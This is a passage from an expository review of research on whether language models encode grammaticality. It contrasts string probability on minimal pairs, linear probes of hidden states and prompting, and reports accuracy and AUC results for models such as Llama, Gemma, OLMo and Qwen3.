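Their example combines "the" or "a" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the eight strings are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People rarely write about several moons because Earth has only one, so the third message is improbable. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

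Suppose that writers make an error with a small probability ε, and that K different errors are possible each time. Under the assumptions of Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, a grammatical string s and a version s′ with one error have approximately the probabilities

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m).

The ratio of the two is K/ε, which does not depend on the message. The next table uses invented figures, with ε = 0.01 and K = 10, so an error makes a string 1,000 times less probable.

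| Message | Grammatical string | Same string with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rare | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²³ |

Comparing the two strings in each row identifies the grammatical one both times. But the common message with an error is 100,000 times as probable as the rare message without one, so no probability threshold classifies all four strings correctly. A model with perfect knowledge of the grammar would have the same problem.

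Sentence length alone leads to the same conclusion. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so only finitely many strings can be more probable than any given ungrammatical string. English has no longest sentence, so infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than that string.

This supports the use of minimal pairs, provided that both sentences express the same message. "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". The moon sentences have a similar flaw, because changing "moons" to "moon" also changes how many moons the sentence is about. Agreement tests usually avoid this by changing only the verb.

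Hu, Wilcox and colleagues also assume that errors are about equally likely whatever the message. They note that this may not hold for deeply nested sentences. Agreement attraction, where a distracting noun makes verb errors more likely, is another exception. People still produce the correct verb much more often than the wrong one in these cases, so the comparison would still work, but with a smaller margin.

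### Testing three predictions

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for English and two smaller models for Chinese.

They predicted that the two sentences in a minimal pair would have similar probabilities, since both express the same message. The sentences' log probabilities were strongly correlated across pairs, and the correlation was weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning.

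Next, they predicted that the difference in log probability between the two sentences in a pair would correlate with the difference in their acceptability. People had rated the acceptability of each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The differences correlated in both languages. The correlation was weaker for less closely matched pairs in English, as predicted, but not clearly weaker in Chinese.

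Finally, they predicted that probability would separate grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across five English datasets, the AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after they corrected for sentence length and word frequency. On the minimal pairs, the same models were right about 80% of the time.

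Two sentences that share almost all their words would have similar probabilities in nearly any language model, including one that had learned no grammar. Such a model would also separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, so these two results are weak evidence that the models have learned grammar. The stronger evidence is their accuracy on the pairs and the match with human ratings. The theory shows that a model can have learned grammar even if no probability threshold separates the two kinds of sentence.

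Leivada and colleagues also object that people do not need a comparison to judge a sentence, and this objection remains. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues answer that a test should suit what it tests, and that language models learn to predict text, not to judge isolated sentences. Another answer is to look for judgments about single sentences somewhere other than the model's probabilities.

### A probe trained on scrambled sentences

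Wang and colleagues looked for such a judgment in the hidden states of six pretrained language models. They left the models unchanged and trained a linear probe on each, whereas the 2016 grammaticality classifier was a whole network that learned from sentences with the wrong verb form.

They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg books as grammatical examples. To make ungrammatical ones, they inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five words, or shuffled five neighbouring words. For example, deleting two words turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible". This method is crude, and some of the damaged sentences may still be grammatical, but Claude Opus 4.6 classed about 94% of the damaged sentences in a sample as unacceptable.

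The probe reads the state at the last token, usually the full stop, and outputs a probability that the sentence is grammatical. Wang and colleagues chose the layer for each model using held-out scrambled sentences, so they did not use the grammar benchmarks in training. They compared the probe with the average log probability per token.

On BLiMP pairs, the probes were right 80 to 88% of the time, compared with 75 to 80% for string probability. With the pairs broken up, the probes had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for string probability. The probes also did better on two collections of sentences not arranged in pairs. The appendix gives separate results for subject-verb agreement.

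| Model | Pairs, probability | Pairs, probe | Unpaired AUC, probability | Unpaired AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 79% | 91% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 88% | 88% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 82% | 95% | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82% | 94% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 83% | 97% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 83% | 95% | 0.61 | 0.86 |

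The probes did this without any training sentences designed to contain agreement errors. For agreement between a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers to, as in "The cats licked themselves", probability did better on pairs (98 to 99%, against 90 to 98% for the probes), but the probes again did better on unpaired sentences.

The probes' lead on pairs may come partly from comparing them with a weak measure of string probability. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, tested six other large models on BLiMP. For all six, the average log probability per token was 2.3 to 2.9 points less accurate than the summed log probability. Scoring whole sentences may also have put probability at a disadvantage on agreement, as it did with Transformer-XL.

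### Plausible sentences and other languages

A probe that had only learned to recognise improbable sentences should also distinguish implausible sentences, such as "The actor won the battle", from plausible ones, such as "The actor won the award". Wang and colleagues tested three sets of such pairs, in which both sentences are grammatical. The probes did substantially worse than string probability, though they had done better on grammar. The probes' scores also correlated only weakly or moderately with probability across sentences (0.09 to 0.47).

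Probes trained on English worked to some degree in other languages without further training. For the larger Gemma 2 model, the AUC was higher with the probe than with string probability in Swedish (0.83 against 0.66), Russian (0.65 against 0.47) and Chinese (0.67 against 0.58). Most gains in the smaller models were more modest.

Dutch was an exception. On pairs from BLiMP-NL, a Dutch counterpart of BLiMP, probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models tested.

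| Model | Dutch pairs, probability | Dutch pairs, probe | Unpaired AUC, probability | Unpaired AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 75% | 69% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 77% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 82% | 73% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 86% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The theory of Hu, Wilcox and colleagues helps explain this pattern. Probability works well on well-matched pairs because both sentences carry the same message, so its effect on their probabilities cancels out. When sentences are unpaired, a score that depends less on the message has the advantage. But that advantage was small in three of the four Dutch comparisons, and the probes beat probability on Chinese pairs in all four models, so the probe's quality in each language matters as well.

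Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English probe. For the smallest Llama model, they had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.60 on languages they were not trained on, compared with 0.57 to 0.68 for the English probe. Wang and colleagues suggest that the large share of English in the model's training text may be the cause.

### Probability and grammaticality pulled apart

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. It has no weights to tune. They average the states of the grammatical sentences, μ₁, and of the ungrammatical ones, μ₀, and take the difference:

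θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

After centring the states, they classify a sentence with state x as grammatical if θ · x > 0. This gives a threshold for judging single sentences, which Leivada and colleagues had demanded that probability provide.

Li and Kim trained the probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 BLiMP constructions. They counted a construction as a success if the probe did significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five points. The success rate ranged from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 94% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, and was generally higher in larger models.

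The English probes that succeeded in this sense averaged only 67% accuracy in a later experiment on five of the best models. When Li and Kim used the probe to compare the two sentences of a pair, it was up to 13.4 points less accurate than probability in the small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in the large ones. The probe's advantage therefore depends on the model. It also depends on the probe. Li and Kim always used the last layer, while Wang and colleagues picked the best layer and found that the middle ones generally worked best.

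Li and Kim tested Katzir's objection most directly by training the probe on grammatical examples from the least probable 20% of sentences and ungrammatical examples from the most probable 20%. A probe that relied on probability would learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical, and would then fail on ordinary test sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and in some it rose. Training on probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones made just as little difference.

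They also tested whether the probe responds to anything that makes a sentence seem odd. Probes trained on properties such as plausibility, truth or how easily one can picture the scene succeeded on about 11% of grammar tests, and grammar probes succeeded on about 11% of tests of those properties. When probes trained on one grammar test were applied to another, the success rate was 56%. Subtracting the direction for these other properties from θ barely changed the results, whereas subtracting the average direction of other grammar probes reduced accuracy to about chance. Some small models were more sensitive to this change.

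### Transfer to and from agreement

If a model has a general representation of grammaticality, a probe trained on one kind of error should detect others. Li and Kim tested this on 40 BLiMP constructions for which they knew the word where the error appears, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". They trained a probe on each construction and tested it on all 40.

The probes worked at the error and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word before the error, where nothing is wrong yet. Leaving out combinations from the same kind of grammar, such as two agreement tests, lowered the success rate by only about 4 points at the error and 2 at the end of the sentence. Accuracy was still higher within one kind of grammar than between kinds, by an average of 14 points at the error and about 7 at the end.

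Six of the 40 constructions test subject-verb agreement. Another ten test agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun, or between a pronoun and its antecedent. Li and Kim count these three forms of agreement as separate kinds of grammar, so some of the transfer between kinds is transfer between forms of agreement, which *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* would lead us to expect. But such pairs make up only about 11% of the combinations between kinds, too few to explain the overall result.

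Li and Kim show the results for individual combinations as heatmaps and print only averages, so their study gives no exact figure for transfer from agreement to, say, word order. Wang and colleagues partly fill this gap. Their probes trained on scrambled sentences detected agreement errors, and their probes trained on BLiMP, which includes agreement, separated ordinary from scrambled sentences almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98).

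### Asking the model

A third method is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical, as a linguist would ask a speaker. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compare two ways of testing the same knowledge. The first is the usual one of comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The second is to quote these words in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities.

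A model could favour "are" in the first case and not in the second. To answer the question, the model must report on its own predictions as well as make them. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues add that a model could learn all of English grammar and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, if its training text never contained the word "grammatical".

Hu and Levy tested six models on predicting words, choosing the more plausible word, and judging sentences singly or in pairs. Reading the probabilities directly generally worked as well as prompting or better. An earlier draft, *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations*, reports that the two measures had a correlation of 0.79 with the simplest prompt for the next word and 0.2 with a prompt asking whether a sentence was good English. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure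 to answer such questions is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammatical knowledge.

The question matters because strong claims have relied on prompting. In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked several OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. They reported that the models tended to answer "yes" and failed to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

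In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the material by writing a matching sentence for each of the 80 sentences and comparing the probabilities that the models gave to the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre-embedding, where people also scored below chance (47.1%). People had accepted a sentence less often when its probability was lower relative to its partner's.

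The original study had also asked people to press one of two keys while letting the models answer freely. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave the models the same wording that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of four models. Two older models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people under the original study's scoring. Leivada and her colleagues replied that comparing people's judgments of single sentences with models' probabilities on pairs holds the two to different standards, but this objection does not apply to the test with identical wording.

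Better prompts can also reverse Hu and Levy's ranking of sentence probability above prompting. Ide and colleagues asked models whether each sentence in a BLiMP pair was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". With this method, the chat version of Llama 3 was right on 88.9% of pairs, compared with 77.1% using sentence probability and 88.6% for people. In the version without chat training, the method was right on 73.6% of pairs, compared with 79.6% using sentence probability. Prompting results therefore depend on a model's training to answer questions as well as on its grammar.

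This was still a comparison of pairs, so it does not meet the demand for judgments of single sentences. Wang and colleagues tested such judgments by giving their six models a few examples and then asking for a yes-or-no answer. The probes were more accurate than prompting on every dataset, but the models had no chat training, which probably put prompting at a disadvantage.

### Structure or only error

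A grammaticality probe shows that a model's states differ after grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but not how the difference arises. A person can notice that "The keys to the cabinet is here" sounds wrong without being able to name the subject, and a network's states could similarly reflect an error without any analysis of the phrases. Li and Kim say they have not yet established a link between the grammaticality boundary and syntactic structure.

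A fairly simple signal could explain the transfer results. Scrambling a sentence and changing "are" to "is" have little in common grammatically, but both create a word that does not fit what came before, and the states might encode that such a word occurred. Li and Kim ruled out the probability of the whole sentence as an explanation, but a sentence made of common words can be probable overall and still contain one very unexpected word. Neither study controls for how unexpected individual words are. The plausibility results count against the simplest version of this explanation, though, because "battle" is also unexpected after "The actor won the" and the probes do poorly on such pairs.

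For a probe to classify agreement, the model must at least have compared the verb with some noun. Only two of BLiMP's six subject-verb constructions put a distracting noun between subject and verb. If that noun always differs in number from the subject, a rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun would fail on both and score at most 67% overall. Wang and colleagues' probes scored 88 to 97%, so their models' states must reflect more than the nearest noun. The states could still reflect a match with the first noun, which is the subject in many such sentences.

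The signal also appears too late to explain how a model chooses a verb. A left-to-right model has to favour "are" over "is" before it reads either, and Li and Kim's probes detected no error until the wrong word had appeared. The number probes and the Pythia circuit concern the model's state before the verb, so they are better evidence about how it finds the subject.

A grammaticality signal might instead help predict later text. Li and Kim mention the hypothesis that models represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and they suggest checking whether grammatical and ungrammatical sentences cluster in the same way. Neither study changed the models' states, so it is unknown whether the models use the information the probes detect. Other researchers have moved states along a probe's direction for grammatical number. Doing the same for grammaticality would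 test whether the signal makes a model more likely to produce an agreement error after reading one.
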